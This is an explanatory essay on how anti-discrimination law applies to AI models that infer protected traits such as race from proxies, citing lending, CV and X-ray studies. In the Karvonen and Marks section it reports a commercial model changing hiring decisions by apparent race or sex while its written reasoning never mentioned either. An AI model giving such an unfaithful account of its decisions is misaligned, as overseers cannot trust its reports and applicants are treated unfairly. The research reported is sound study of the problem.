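# Who decides which internal features an AI model is forbidden to use

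## What it means for a model to use a forbidden characteristic

Anti-discrimination law limits when employers, landlords, lenders and public bodies may treat people differently because of certain traits, called protected characteristics. *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025), a study of machine-learning tools under British law, lists the nine in Britain's Equality Act 2010: race, sex, age, disability, sexual orientation, religion or belief, gender reassignment, pregnancy and maternity, and being married or in a civil partnership. The Act covers financial services, with small exceptions. The United States has different statutes for different sectors, and the main one for lending is the Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974.

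Statistical models now make or shape many of the decisions these laws cover. A model can depend on a protected characteristic that nobody gave it, because other facts about a person reveal it. Researchers can also find patterns inside some models that track race or sex, and remove them with partial success. Somebody can therefore choose which patterns a model may use, but there is little law on who should make that choice.

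### A lender that never sees race

Suppose a lender uses a model to score applications for personal loans. The form has no box for race. Applicants give their postcode, school and job history, and can add a few sentences about what the money is for. The model, trained on the repayment records of past borrowers, uses this information to estimate the chance of default, and the lender refuses anyone above a cut-off. A legislator who wanted to keep race out of these decisions could apply a ban to the inputs, the model's internal features or the outcomes.

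A ban on inputs restricts the data that the lender may feed to the model. It is easy to enforce because an inspector only has to read the list of fields. *Bridging Research Gaps Between Academic Research and Legal Investigations of Algorithmic Discrimination* (2025) notes that technical work on fairness often equates intentional discrimination with the use of protected variables. But Tschantz (2022), in *What is Proxy Discrimination?*, observes that few researchers favour hiding an attribute, because a learning algorithm can in effect reconstruct it from the attributes that remain. In a segregated city, postcode and school together may predict an applicant's race fairly accurately even if neither does so alone. Legislators can ban postcode and school too, but if they keep banning proxies, the lender will eventually have no data left to base predictions on.

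Neighbourhood data can change a lending decision. In *Hidden in the Reasons*, Agarwal, Wilson and colleagues (2026) gave four small open language models 8,373 real US mortgage applications, each in two versions. One version described the applicant's actual neighbourhood, where minority residents were concentrated, and the other described a mostly White neighbourhood of similar relative income in the same metropolitan area. The applicant's finances were the same in both. Three of the four models refused the minority-neighbourhood version significantly more often, while the fourth showed almost no gap. The largest gap was for Hispanic neighbourhoods in New York, where one model refused 54.7% of applications, compared with 34.0% when the same applications described a mostly White neighbourhood. The prompt stated the area's minority percentage, so the models did not have to infer it from an address.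 The lender in the running example is a harder case because its form does not include that percentage.

A ban on internal features would leave the application form unchanged and limit what the model infers from it, a restriction nobody could have enforced against a human loan officer. The lender could still use postcode for what it reveals about, say, local unemployment, provided the model did not also use it to estimate race and let that estimate affect the score.

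A ban on outcomes ignores the machinery altogether and compares results between groups: approval rates, interest rates, or the model's errors. It can collide with a ban on inputs. Coots, Bartlett and colleagues (2025), in *Algorithmic Bias in Lending*, audited about 80,000 personal loans from a US online platform whose model excluded race and sex. Loans to Black borrowers returned 7.7% a year, against 8.3% to 8.8% for White, Hispanic and Asian borrowers, and loans to men returned 8.3% against 9.1% for women. A low return suggests that the lender charged a group too little for its risk, so on this evidence the blind model favoured Black borrowers and men, and women overpaid. The platform withheld its own risk score, and the researchers therefore trained a substitute on the same data. It underestimated the risk of Black borrowers and overestimated that of women. Adding race and sex to the inputs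 corrected the errors, but a lender that did so would, in the researchers' view, break fair lending law. (The platform had also estimated its borrowers' race and sex from their names, so the group figures carry some error of their own.)

### Direct and indirect discrimination

Discrimination law has two main concepts, which British lawyers call direct and indirect discrimination and American lawyers call disparate treatment and disparate impact. It does not classify its bans by whether they apply to inputs, internal features or outcomes.

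Under Section 13 of the Equality Act 2010, a person directly discriminates by treating someone less favourably than they treat or would treat others "because of a protected characteristic". The test is the reason for the treatment, even if the decision-maker has the facts wrong. The government's explanatory notes, *Equality Act 2010, Commentary on Sections* (2010), give an example of direct race discrimination in which an employer rejects a white applicant after wrongly assuming from his African-sounding name that he is black. The lender's model is in roughly the same position as this employer, who had no record of the man's race and guessed it from his name. It is much less clear whether a model's guess can be a "reason" in the same sense. American law usually describes disparate treatment as intentional, and a model has no intentions in the ordinary sense.

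Indirect discrimination means applying a neutral rule that disadvantages a protected group without sufficient justification. Section 19 of the Equality Act 2010 covers any "provision, criterion or practice", which is broad enough to include a scoring model. Landmark Chambers' *Indirect Discrimination* (2020) describes a woman who successfully challenged a uniform height requirement on the ground that women are generally shorter than men. She did not have to show that anyone intended to exclude women. A textbook chapter, *Understanding United States anti-discrimination law*, describes the stages of the classic American version in employment cases. The claimant shows a disproportionate difference in selection rates, the employer offers a business justification, and the claimant can still win by pointing to an alternative practice that would serve the same purpose with less discrimination. How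 far the doctrine now applies in the United States is disputed.

Whether the lender has discriminated indirectly depends mostly on the outcomes of its decisions, and then on whether it can justify them. Direct discrimination depends on the reason for a decision, which could lie in an input or in something the model has inferred.

### From an application form to an internal feature

The lender's model has to read free text, so suppose it is a neural network of the kind behind current language models. It converts the application into lists of numbers, one for each word or fragment of a word. Each layer of the network multiplies these numbers by weights, combines them and passes the results to the next layer, until the last layer produces a score. The weights stay fixed once training ends. The numbers passed between layers are called activations, and they differ for every applicant. Google's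 Gemma 2B, a small model that researchers have used in work on race, has 18 layers, each holding 2,048 numbers per word fragment.

Nobody writes the rules a model uses to turn a postcode into a score. Training adjusts the model's weights to reduce error, using any information that helps. A Stanford AI Lab explainer on discrimination law gives an extreme case, in which a bank's model must predict customers' income knowing only their sex. It does best by predicting the male average for men and the female average for women. If the form omits race but race is associated with repayment in the training data, the same process pushes the model to use whatever combination of postcode, school and phrasing best approximates race.

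An internal feature is a pattern in the activations that corresponds to a concept. A single unit of the network, called a neuron, may respond to several unrelated concepts, as *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) explains, though how commonly this happens is disputed. Researchers therefore often look for directions instead. The 2,048 numbers fix a point in a space of 2,048 dimensions, and a direction is a particular weighting of those numbers. If applications from Black and White borrowers lie on average at different distances along some direction, that direction is a candidate for a race feature. Barez and colleagues reserve the word "feature" for structures that also influence the model's behaviour, while others use it for any pattern that tracks a concept. The looser sense suits a legal inquiry better because it leaves open whether the pattern influences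 the model's behaviour, which is the question in dispute.

A probe is the standard instrument for finding out what the activations contain. It is a small classifier, separate from the model, which takes the activations as its input and tries to predict a label. In its simplest form it computes

*ŷ = g(w · h + b)*

where *h* is the list of activations for one applicant, *w* is a list of weights that the probe learns, *b* is a constant, and *g* converts the total into a prediction such as "Black" or "White". The investigator trains the probe on applicants whose race is known and then tests it on others. If it does well, information about race is present in the activations. The lender in the example would meet a practical snag at once, since it has no race labels to train with and would have to estimate them, as the platform in the audit by Coots and colleagues did.

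### A readable feature may play no part in the decision

A successful probe shows that race can be read from the activations. It does not show that the model reads it. Suppose the last layer of the lender's network held just two numbers for each applicant: *r*, which rises when the form points to a Black applicant, and *j*, which rises with gaps in the job history. The default score is

*score = a × r + c × j*

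If training has set *a* to 0, a probe can still recover race from *r* as accurately as the form allows, but doubling *r* for every applicant would not change any loan decision. If *a* is 0.3, the race estimate counts against Black applicants. If Black applicants in the lender's area have had more interrupted careers, they will get fewer loans even when *a* is 0, because *j* reflects those interruptions. This last case would violate a ban on unequal outcomes but not a ban on using the race feature.

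Real networks carry information that their task doesn't require. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) trained models to predict whether one sentence follows from another, using only pairs in which the main verbs were in the past tense. Tense could not help with that task, since it never varied. Probes still recovered tense from these models with 78% to 83% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%, and did about as well on models trained with mixed tenses. Much of the information came from word representations learned in earlier training; without these, accuracy fell to between 60% and 63%. The models were small and of an older type, but a lender that builds on a general-purpose language model inherits far more information. Tschantz makes the same distinction between carrying information and using it for ordinary data fields. In lending, a zip code has proxy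 capacity for race if the two are correlated, but proxy use requires the zip code to affect the model's output.

To show that a model uses a feature, an investigator has to change the feature and see whether the decision changes. Nguyen and Tan (2025), in *On the Effectiveness and Generalization of Race Representations for Debiasing High-Stakes Decisions*, did this with Gemma 2B and a small LLaMA model, which judged invented university and job applicants whose names suggested a race. They searched each model's activations for a set of directions that represented race. Copying the values along those directions from one applicant's run into another's should make the model decide as if the second applicant had the first one's name. With the best sets, this worked 74% to 85% of the time, so both models were representing race and using it in their decisions. However, the set that most effectively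 reduced bias in Gemma took up 500 of the 2,048 dimensions, and it could stop working when the researchers reworded the prompt.

*Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Karvonen and Marks, 2025) comes closer to the lender's case, because its clue to race was a school. Karvonen and Marks added one line to anonymised CVs, giving membership of an alumni network at either a historically Black college or a mainly White one. The models favoured the candidates from the Black colleges. A college signals more than race, as the researchers concede, but most of the preference disappeared when they neutralised a race direction found in a separate set of texts. This is good evidence that the preference depended on the model's estimate of race. Asking the model would not have revealed this. In a related test, one commercial model changed its decision on 63 CVs when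 only the candidate's apparent race or sex changed, and its written reasoning never mentioned either.

A negative result is weaker evidence than a positive one. If removing a feature doesn't change the model's decisions, the model may have ignored the feature, or it may hold the same information elsewhere. Barez and colleagues warn against concluding from unchanged behaviour that a feature was unused.

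### Why the statutes leave the matter open

The main American statutes date from between 1964 and 1990, and the British Act from 2010. Legislators wrote them with human decision-makers in mind, and nobody could inspect a loan officer's mind for a representation of an applicant's race. Courts instead infer reasons by comparing similar applicants, weighing statistics and past remarks, and testing whether the stated explanation is a pretext. Because the statutes refer to reasons and effects rather than representations, it is hard to say what they require of a lender whose model contains a race feature that does nothing, or one that the lender could delete and has not.

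One question is which features count as proxies. A direction that tracks race itself is an easy case, but the lender's model may also have directions for a particular school or district, and lawyers and computer scientists define "proxy" in competing ways. Another question is which proxies the lender may still use. Gaps in a job history are more common among women who have left work to raise children, and they may also predict default. According to Coots and colleagues, US courts have accepted only creditworthiness as a justification for disparities in lending, but almost anything a default model learns arguably measures creditworthiness.

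Whoever edits the model has to decide which characteristics it is forbidden to use, and does so by choosing the labels, training the probe and deciding what to delete. Karvonen and Marks worked with only two races, Black and White, which they acknowledge is a limit of their study. A lender that copied their method unchanged would be deciding, without authority from a statute or court, not to give its Asian and Hispanic applicants the same protection.

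## What makes a feature a proxy

A lender that wants to remove proxies for race from its model must first decide which features are proxies. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025), a paper on biased data and the EU's AI Act, uses the simplest rule, defining proxies as features that correlate with protected attributes. By that rule, nearly every field on a loan form is a proxy, because most facts about a person correlate at least slightly with race or sex.

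A strong correlation with a sensitive trait doesn't settle whether a feature is a proxy for it. Tschantz gives the example of a model that predicts sickle cell anaemia from a genetic test for the sickle haemoglobin allele. The test result correlates with race, but it predicts the disease because the allele causes it, so it would be odd to call the test a proxy for race. Correlations also vary with the population. Tschantz imagines a hiring tool with a feature that has no correlation with a sensitive trait worldwide, a strong one in the United States, none in Georgia and a strong one in Atlanta. If the vendor markets the tool worldwide but most of its users are in Atlanta, somebody has to decide which population counts.

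Tschantz surveyed earlier definitions of proxy discrimination and broke them into elements. Besides proxy capacity and proxy use, a definition may require that the model have no access to the protected characteristic, or that its decisions differ between groups. It may also require that the model use the feature because of its proxy capacity, or because the characteristic is unavailable. Tschantz found no combination of elements that was clearly necessary and sufficient, and concluded that "proxy discrimination" refers to a cluster of related concerns.

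In *Why The Proxy Problem Is So Hard* (2025), the law professor Deborah Hellman finds that, to connect a proxy to a protected characteristic, scholars and courts have looked for a statistical relationship, a history of discrimination, or somebody's intention.

### A statistical link

*Proxy Discrimination in the Age of Artificial Intelligence and Big Data* (Prince and Schwarcz, 2020) gives the main statistical account. It treats proxy discrimination as a kind of disparate impact in which a neutral practice is useful to a firm "at least in part" because it disadvantages a protected group. In its example, a life insurer uses a model that charges more to members of a Facebook group promoting genetic testing among African Americans for BRCA variants, which strongly predict certain cancers. Membership predicts claims because members are relatively likely to have a family history of these cancers.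 If the insurer already knew each applicant's genetic predisposition, membership would probably not improve its predictions.

Some invented figures show how the test works. Say that 30% of people with the predisposition make an early claim, and 10% of people without it. If 80% of group members have the predisposition, against 5% of everyone else, the insurer will see early claims from 26% of members and 11% of non-members. But among people who have the predisposition, members and non-members both claim at 30%. With *Y* for the outcome, *F* for the feature and *C* for the protected characteristic, the condition is

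*Pr(Y | F, C) = Pr(Y | C), although Pr(Y | F) ≠ Pr(Y)*

so the feature predicts the outcome, but adds nothing once the characteristic is known.

According to Prince and Schwarcz, the same Facebook group is probably not a proxy for race, even though the higher premiums fall mostly on Black applicants. If factors such as income and access to healthcare explain any racial difference in life expectancy, membership would predict claims just as well among applicants of one race.

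Hellman restates the definition strictly, so that a feature is a proxy only if all its predictive power comes through the protected characteristic. She tests this definition on a case she calls unintentional redlining, after the old practice in which financial firms refused to serve mainly Black districts. A bank's algorithm receives no information about race, but it uses zip code to predict repayment, and as a result the bank disproportionately turns away Black and Latino borrowers. Zip code also reflects wealth and income, and would predict repayment among borrowers of the same race, so it fails the strict test even though many people would still call it a proxy.

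The words "at least in part" in the original definition make this verdict less certain. Suppose 60% of borrowers in one postcode are Black, and 14% of Black borrowers and 12% of White borrowers there default. In another postcode, 10% of borrowers are Black, and the default rates are 8% and 6%. The overall gap between the postcodes is 7 percentage points. Between borrowers of the same race it is 6 points, so the remaining point comes through race, and postcode is a proxy to that extent. However, Prince and Schwarcz also require that the characteristic predict the outcome in ways that neutral data cannot capture more directly. If savings explain the difference in default rates between Black and White neighbours, and the lender starts to record savings, postcode stops being a proxy for race.

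Sharma (2026), in *Now You See Me Now You Don't*, attributes a definition like the strict one to the US Federal Reserve and objects that it makes a feature's status as a proxy depend on what the model predicts. Under that definition, postcode could be a proxy in a model that predicts loan defaults but not in one that predicts insurance claims. Sharma, who works for the lending platform Upstart, prefers a numerical test of how much a feature reveals about group membership, regardless of what the model predicts. That test would suit a company drawing up a list of banned fields, but it suits a court less well because discrimination law restricts decisions, not data fields as such.

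The strict test also has a technical weakness. When two features predict an outcome equally well, some learning methods split the weight between them. An auditor who compares models with and without one of the features may then conclude that either is a proxy for the other, depending on which feature the auditor started with. Tschantz points out that only someone who knows the subject can tell which feature is the proxy.

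### A history of discrimination

Hellman had earlier proposed, and then criticised, an account of proxies that covers unintentional redlining. On this account, a feature is a proxy if it correlates with a protected characteristic because of past discrimination or injustice. Zip code qualifies because discrimination plausibly helped determine who lives where.

The philosopher Gabbrielle Johnson makes a related argument in *The Hard Proxy Problem* (2024). In the definition that Hellman quotes, a feature is a proxy when it picks out the people it does because of a causal chain that began with acts of discrimination against members of the protected group. The feature need not correlate with the group today, and Johnson calls the focus on correlation "a red herring".

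Suppose a city once confined Black families to a single district, and the district's housing is still in bad repair long after most of them have left. On Johnson's account, a lender that avoided the district would seem to be using a proxy for race, even though few of the people it refused would be Black. The account may be too broad. Hellman observes that income would count as a proxy for race wherever past discrimination explains why some people earn less, and income is about the most obvious thing for a lender to ask about.

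Johnson also allows that an algorithm may explicitly represent the protected characteristic itself, in which case proxy discrimination becomes "regular, old, run-of-the-mill discrimination". A lender's neural network that estimates an applicant's race and lowers the score accordingly seems to be an example, if a direction in its activations counts as an explicit representation. If it does, one could object to the network without tracing the history of postcodes.

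### An intention to select the group

The intentional account comes from the U.S. Supreme Court's *Personnel Administrator of Massachusetts v. Feeney* (1979). Massachusetts law placed veterans who passed a civil service exam ahead of nearly everyone else who passed. Helen Feeney, a state employee who was not a veteran, got the second-highest score for a job with the Board of Dental Examiners in 1971 but was ranked sixth, behind five male veterans. Over 98% of the state's veterans were men.

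The Court upheld the law by seven votes to two. It accepted that legislators must have known the effect on women, but held that a discriminatory purpose requires more than knowledge. The legislature must have chosen or reaffirmed the policy at least partly "because of," not merely "in spite of," its adverse effects on the group. An inevitable effect can support a strong inference of purpose, but the Court found that the evidence in this case indicated otherwise. Hellman bases a theory of proxies on the ruling, under which veteran status is a proxy for sex only if somebody selects it because it correlates with sex. The case concerned only what the Constitution forbids a state to do, and private lenders are subject to statutes with their own wording.

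The justices also disagreed about which figures mattered. The law disadvantaged 1,867,000 men and 2,954,000 women, and Justice Stevens thought the number of men was large enough to rule out an intention to favour men as a class. Justice Marshall, dissenting, instead emphasised that 47% of men over 18 in the state were veterans, against 0.8% of women. A veteran was therefore almost certainly a man, but only about 61% of non-veterans were women.

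Marshall's dissent comes close to the historical account. Few women were veterans because for decades the armed forces had capped their numbers and set stricter entry requirements for them. Marshall would have made the state prove that sex played no part in its choice. The majority conceded that enlistment policies may well have been discriminatory, but said this history was "not on trial".

### The same cases under each account

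The table applies the accounts to the insurer, the bank and the state of Massachusetts. Its first row uses Hellman's simpler version of the Facebook example, which involves a support group for people with a particular genetic disease.

| Case | Statistical | Historical | Intentional |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support group for a genetic disease | Proxy: membership predicts claims only through genetic risk | Probably not a proxy: people with an illness seek each other out anyway | Not a proxy: nobody chose membership in order to reach people with the gene |
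| Unintentional redlining by postcode | Not a proxy on the strict reading; possibly one in part on the original wording | Proxy: past discrimination helps explain who lives where | Not a proxy: the bank wanted to predict repayment |
| Veterans' preference | Not a proxy: its use to the state did not depend on excluding women | Probably a proxy: military rules kept women from becoming veterans | Not a proxy: the legislature acted in spite of the effect on women |

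The statistical account fits the veterans' preference awkwardly, because Massachusetts was rewarding service, not predicting anything. A definition based on correlation alone would make veteran status a proxy for sex. The historical entry is also debatable. The Court attributed the shortage of female veterans largely to women never having been subject to the draft, but whether the draft discriminated against women or against men is a separate question.

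Under the intentional account, none of these cases involves a proxy. The account does cover the bankers who first drew lines around Black districts to exclude the people living there, but Hellman concludes that it would cover almost no features in machine learning, where an algorithm selects features because they predict the target. A lender might look inside its model, find that a race feature was lowering scores, and keep the feature because removing it would make the model less accurate. Even then, the lender could say it acted in spite of the effect on Black applicants. A court might draw an adverse inference from the lender's knowledge, but under *Feeney* knowledge alone is not enough.

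### What the label is for

Hellman accepts all three accounts as descriptions of how people use the word "proxy" and sees no way to show that one of them gives the correct meaning. A reader who decides that the support group is a proxy for genetic risk is probably answering a different question, which is whether the law should treat discrimination against the group's members like discrimination against people with the gene.

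Hellman thinks this second, normative sense is the one worth defining. Calling a feature a proxy in this sense means that anyone who uses it should face the same burden of justification as someone who uses the protected characteristic directly. The use isn't necessarily wrong, since a decision-maker can sometimes meet that burden. But the label matters a great deal in practice. Under the US Constitution, a state that classifies people by race must satisfy strict scrutiny, while a neutral rule with unequal effects is much easier to defend. Weerts, Kelly-Lyth and colleagues (2024) point out in *Unlawful Proxy Discrimination* that direct discrimination in EU law generally has no objective-justification defence.

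If the label has this function, choosing a definition requires an argument about when a feature deserves the treatment. Hellman compares this to a club whose members may appoint someone to vote for them. Suppose the rules let the club's president appoint the stand-in, and the absent member has no say in how that person votes. The stand-in is a proxy under the rules, but shouldn't count as one if the point of voting is for members to make their own choices. By the same reasoning, a theory of proxies in discrimination law depends on what discrimination is and why the law protects certain traits.

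Philosophers disagree about what it means to treat someone worse "because" of a trait. Hellman imagines an employer, Jack, who hires a White applicant, Jane, over a Black applicant, Jamal. Jack sincerely rejects race as a criterion but unconsciously rates Jamal lower for being Black. He has discriminated by race if "because" refers to the causes of his decision, but not if it refers to the reasons he thinks justify it.

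On the reasons view, only the intentional account is possible. A model doesn't take anything as a reason, so it uses proxies only where a person has told it to find them. Hellman mentions, but does not pursue, the possible response that some processes inside a model resemble acting for a reason closely enough to count. An internal race estimate that changes the score would be an obvious candidate. On the causes view, which Hellman prefers, all three accounts remain possible, and only features with no causal connection to the protected trait are ruled out as proxies.

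The choice then depends on why the law protects the trait. Hellman thinks it protects race and sex because treating people differently by these traits is more likely to demean them than treating them differently by, say, the first letter of their surname. On her view, a feature is a proxy if using it conveys much the same message as using the trait. This makes attendance at Wellesley, a women's college, a proxy for sex in hiring. Zip code is plausibly a proxy for race in lending, but it is a closer case because its message comes from the public memory of redlining. A preference for first-generation students is not a proxy in this sense, even if a college adopts it to admit more Black and Latino applicants, because it does not denigrate anyone in the way a racial classification might.

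Hellman does not defend this theory of protection in the draft, and it gives strange results for machine learning. Excluding Wellesley graduates has a public meaning, but a weighted combination of forty fields, or a direction among 2,048 activations, has none until somebody discovers and describes it. Such a feature may still reveal an applicant's race better than a postcode does. Under this theory, a lender could lower its legal risk by replacing features that people recognise with ones they don't.

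Other features would count as proxies under other theories of why the law protects a characteristic. Prince and Schwarcz discuss several aims of anti-discrimination law, including spreading risk across society, not deterring people from socially valuable behaviour, and undoing the effects of past discrimination. If the law protects genetic information so that people will not be afraid to take a test, an insurer that penalises membership of a patients' group does similar harm, and membership should count as a proxy whatever it expresses. If the law protects race in order to undo past discrimination, the history of a postcode matters directly. The right definition of a proxy may therefore differ between protected characteristics, and a lender could need one list of proxies for race and another for disability. Davies and Douglas argue similarly about criminal sentencing in *Learning to Discriminate*,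 saying that a perfect proxy for race is a problem on some explanations of why discrimination is wrong.

### Whether Johnson can avoid the moral question

Johnson thinks there is a fact about whether a feature is "meaningfully about" a protected group, and that the history of the feature's use determines it. To find that fact, she starts from cases that feel morally dubious and assumes they must involve a significant connection to the group. Hellman replies that selecting cases by moral intuition may lead to a theory of what should count as a proxy rather than a theory of what is one.

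Johnson could reasonably answer that moral discomfort might be evidence of a connection without being part of it, much as pain is evidence of an injury. The support group is a difficult case for this answer. Many people would find the insurer's use of it dubious even though no history of discrimination lies behind it, so either the intuition is misleading or the definition leaves something out. Johnson could fall back on explicit representation and say that the insurer's model in effect encodes who carries the gene. That may be true of a large network, but a simple formula that adds a surcharge for membership doesn't represent anyone's genes.

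Engineers want the concept of a proxy to help them decide which features to delete, but on Hellman's account they can apply it only after someone has settled what the law is protecting and why. Tschantz reached much the same view from the technical side, concluding that the term is useful for raising a set of concerns but is not enough on its own to sort features into permitted and prohibited ones.

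### When the feature is part of the trait

All of these accounts assume that the feature and the protected characteristic are separate, which may not always be true. If an employer refuses to hire anyone who uses a wheelchair, for example, it is hard to say whether wheelchair use is a proxy for disability or an aspect of it. Hellman thinks the answer makes no practical difference, since the law should treat the refusal as disability discrimination either way.

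Race is more contentious. The philosopher Lily Hu, whom Hellman discusses, holds that some of the correlations machine learning finds with the category "Black" are among the social facts that make up the category. *The Algorithmic Racial Proxy*, a law review article, takes the related view that race results when powerful people attach political meaning to certain variables in order to rank human beings. On such a view, living in a segregated district may be part of being Black in a particular city. Hellman's normative definition would include many such features, but not necessarily all, because a feature could be part of race without carrying the same message.

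If Hu is right, the statistical test makes much less sense, because it compares people of the same race who live in different districts, which requires race to stay fixed while the district changes. Deleting a race feature from a model has the same problem. An engineer might train a probe on the labels "Black" and "White" and remove the direction it finds, but leave the model's information about neighbourhoods, schools and dialect in place. This assumes that race is whatever the labels record.

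## How models rebuild a characteristic removed from their inputs

Suppose a lender trains a model on scores that its loan officers gave in the past. The officers added 2 points for each year an applicant had spent in the same job and took off 10 points if the applicant was Black. With *y* for the score, *x* for years in the job, and *s* equal to 1 for Black applicants and 0 for White ones,

*y = 2x − 10s*

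The lender deletes *s* from the data and fits a new model on *x* alone. Black applicants in this data have spent less time in their jobs on average, and each extra year makes an applicant 10 percentage points less likely to be Black. A regression of *s* on *x* therefore has a slope of −0.1:

*s = a − 0.1x + u*

Here *a* is a constant and *u* is the part of *s* that *x* cannot predict. Putting this into the first equation gives

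*y = 2x − 10(a − 0.1x + u) = 3x − 10a − 10u*

Since *u* is uncorrelated with *x*, the new model gives *x* a weight of 3, although the officers awarded only 2 points for each year in a job. The extra point arises because *x* is also a proxy for race: applicants who have stayed longer in a job are less likely to be Black.

Statisticians call this omitted-variable bias. Žliobaitė (2017), in *Fairness-aware machine learning*, gives the general formula for the change in the weight on *x*:

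*Δ = β × Cov(x, s) / Var(x)*

where β is the weight that *s* had in the true relation. In the lender's case this is −10 × −0.1 = 1. Collecting more data doesn't help. The bias is zero only if *s* had no effect in the first place or is uncorrelated with *x*. (Training the model with *s* and removing that term afterwards restores the weight of 2.)

Žliobaitė also gives the example of an imaginary society that pays people 1,000 a month plus 100 for each year of education, but pays immigrants 500 less. A model fitted to data on ten people, with ethnicity left out, predicts 602 plus 128 for each year of education. The average gap between natives and immigrants falls from 760 to 333. Education at its original rate of 100 a year explains 260 of that, and the other 73 comes from the higher rate, which partly stands in for ethnicity. The new model penalises people with little schooling, whether or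 not they are immigrants. A native with one year of education drops from 1,100 to 730, while an immigrant with ten years rises from 1,500 to 1,882.

### Many weak clues

Only 73 of the original penalty of 500 returns, because education predicts ethnicity poorly in this data. Dropping *s* from a linear model has the same effect as keeping its original weight but replacing its value with the best linear prediction from the remaining features. The share of the penalty that returns as a gap between group averages equals R², the share of the variation in *s* that the remaining features explain, which is about 15% with education alone. If a lender has hundreds of fields that together predict race almost perfectly, nearly all of the penalty returns.

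A model can infer a removed characteristic by combining many fields that each predict it only weakly. If each of 25 yes-or-no facts points to the right group for 60% of people, a majority vote of those facts is right about 85% of the time. With 101 such facts, the vote is right about 98% of the time. Both figures assume that the facts are independent within each group. Real fields overlap, so accuracy rises more slowly as fields are added.

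Fields can also reveal a removed characteristic in combination, even when each is useless alone. Suppose a city's church schools have mostly Black pupils in the east and mostly White pupils in the west, while its state schools have the reverse. If the numbers balance, knowing only the type of school or only the side of the city doesn't help predict a pupil's race, but knowing both helps a great deal. A simple linear model would miss this pattern unless somebody added the combination as a separate field, while a neural network can learn it from the original two.

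Tan, Khoo and colleagues (2026), in *Small Changes, Big Impact*, measured how clues add up in CVs without names. They generated 100 CVs for jobs in Singapore and made 40 versions of each, adding languages, activities, volunteering and hobbies associated with men or women from four ethnic groups. They asked a language model, Gemini 3 Flash, to guess each candidate's sex from more and more of these clues, and scored the guesses by F1, which is 1 when there are no missed cases or false alarms. The score was 0.47 with languages alone, 0.77 once activities were added, 0.86 with volunteering and 0.98 with hobbies. For ethnicity, languages alone raised the score from 0.13 to about 0.97. The researchers drew the clues from stereotypes, so ordinary CVs probably reveal less.

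### Banning one proxy after another

Overlap between fields limits what a ban can achieve. Suppose postcode alone explains 30% of the variation in race, school alone explains 25%, and the two together explain 35%. A lender's model with both fields reproduces 3.5 points of the officers' 10-point penalty. If a regulator bans postcode, the retrained model puts more weight on school and still reproduces 2.5 points.

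The replacement may be hard to spot in advance. Lasso, a common method, sets many weights to exactly zero, and Tschantz points out that it may drop either of two fields that carry the same information. An auditor could see a weight of zero on school and conclude that the field was harmless, but school could then gain weight when the model was refitted without postcode.

Text contains especially many substitutes for a removed characteristic. Leininger, Veit and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness Beyond Anonymization*, took 30 real job-matching profiles with no personal details and paired each with 40 invented names. They had several language models write a German CV for every pair. Then they deleted the names, converted gendered job titles to a common form, and trained a simple word-counting classifier to tell which CVs the models had written for a man's name. They measured its success by AUC,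 the chance that it scores a random CV from one group above a random CV from the other, where 0.5 is guessing. The AUC was 0.90 for CVs from GPT-4o-mini, 0.92 for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and 0.75 for the smaller Qwen 3 8B.

The strongest clue to gender was *Fachkraft*, a neutral term for a skilled worker that German speakers often choose to be inclusive. The models used it more for women. For men, GPT-4o-mini more often used the gendered terms *Fachmann* or *Fachfrau*. The researchers had merged these two into one form, which hid the word's gender but not the choice of a gendered word over a neutral one. The classifier could barely separate German from Turkish names, with AUCs between 0.50 and 0.54 for the same three models. The study did not test whether employers' screening systems use the signal.

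### Race in X-rays

Medical images are an extreme case because they have no fields to ban. In *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022) trained models to predict patients' self-reported race from scans, a task radiologists generally believed was impossible. The AUC was 0.91–0.99 for X-rays, 0.87–0.96 for chest CT scans, and 0.81 for mammograms.

The researchers tested several clues the models might have used to recognise race. Body-mass index alone predicted race with an AUC of only 0.55, and a combination of age, sex, disease and build reached at most 0.65. Removing bone density information made little difference. In most cases, the models did almost as well with one ninth of an image as with the whole, and they still recognised race in images filtered so heavily that a person could make out no anatomy.

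Later work suggests that models predict race from the way the images were made as well as from the body. *RadDiff* (2026), which uses a system that describes in words how sets of scans differ, compared X-rays of White and Asian patients and attributed the predictions largely to non-biological factors. For heart scans, *An investigation into the causes of race bias* found that accuracy stayed high after the researchers removed the heart from the image. The models responded most to areas such as fat under the skin and to flaws in the image. *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness* (2026) identifies the patient's position during the X-ray as a major contributor.

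It is less clear that models trained to diagnose disease use race. The same paper describes earlier evidence that diagnostic models encoded race about as strongly as a network trained on ImageNet, a set of everyday photographs. If so, training to diagnose disease added little or no encoding of race beyond what a general-purpose network already had.

*Race and gender differences in medical imaging models* (2026) examined 299 chest X-ray models on data from two hospitals. None of the models differed significantly by race in its ability to rank sick patients above healthy ones. But with the same cut-off for all patients, the rate of false alarms differed significantly by race in 259 models at one hospital and 140 at the other. Among models trained on radiologists' reports, the median gap was 9.2 percentage points when the reports omitted demographic terms and 10.2 when they named the patient's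 race, sex and age band. Removing race from the text therefore made little difference, as would be expected if the models reconstructed it. This does not prove reconstruction, because differences in the patients' health or in the images could produce a similar gap.

### From carrying a characteristic to using it

The X-ray findings are mostly about a model's capacity to form proxies. *Proxy Discrimination in Data-Driven Systems* (Datta, Fredrikson and colleagues, 2017) defines when a model uses one. A model uses a proxy for a protected characteristic if it contains an intermediate computation that is strongly associated with the characteristic and causally influences the output. The computation may be a single field or something the model builds from several fields.

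In their examples, a bank has applicants from four zip codes, two mostly White and two mostly Black. If the bank approves applicants from the two White zip codes, it is using a proxy for race. If it approves applicants from one White and one Black zip code, it isn't, even though it could have worked out race from the data it holds.

Datta and colleagues separate these cases by requiring the association to run in both directions. Zip code predicts race in both examples, but in the second, race does not predict whether an applicant lives in one of the approved zip codes, so that computation is not a proxy. Without this condition, almost every model with many inputs would fail the test, because the inputs together usually predict any protected characteristic.

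A bank can also hide proxy use. Suppose it approves only keen applicants from White zip codes and only half-hearted ones from Black zip codes, expecting the half-hearted applicants to turn the loan down. If half of each group is keen, both groups have a 50% approval rate, even though the model sorts applicants by race to reach its decisions. Datta and colleagues therefore look inside the model, and they prove that no definition of proxy use based only on a model's inputs and outputs can satisfy a set of natural requirements.

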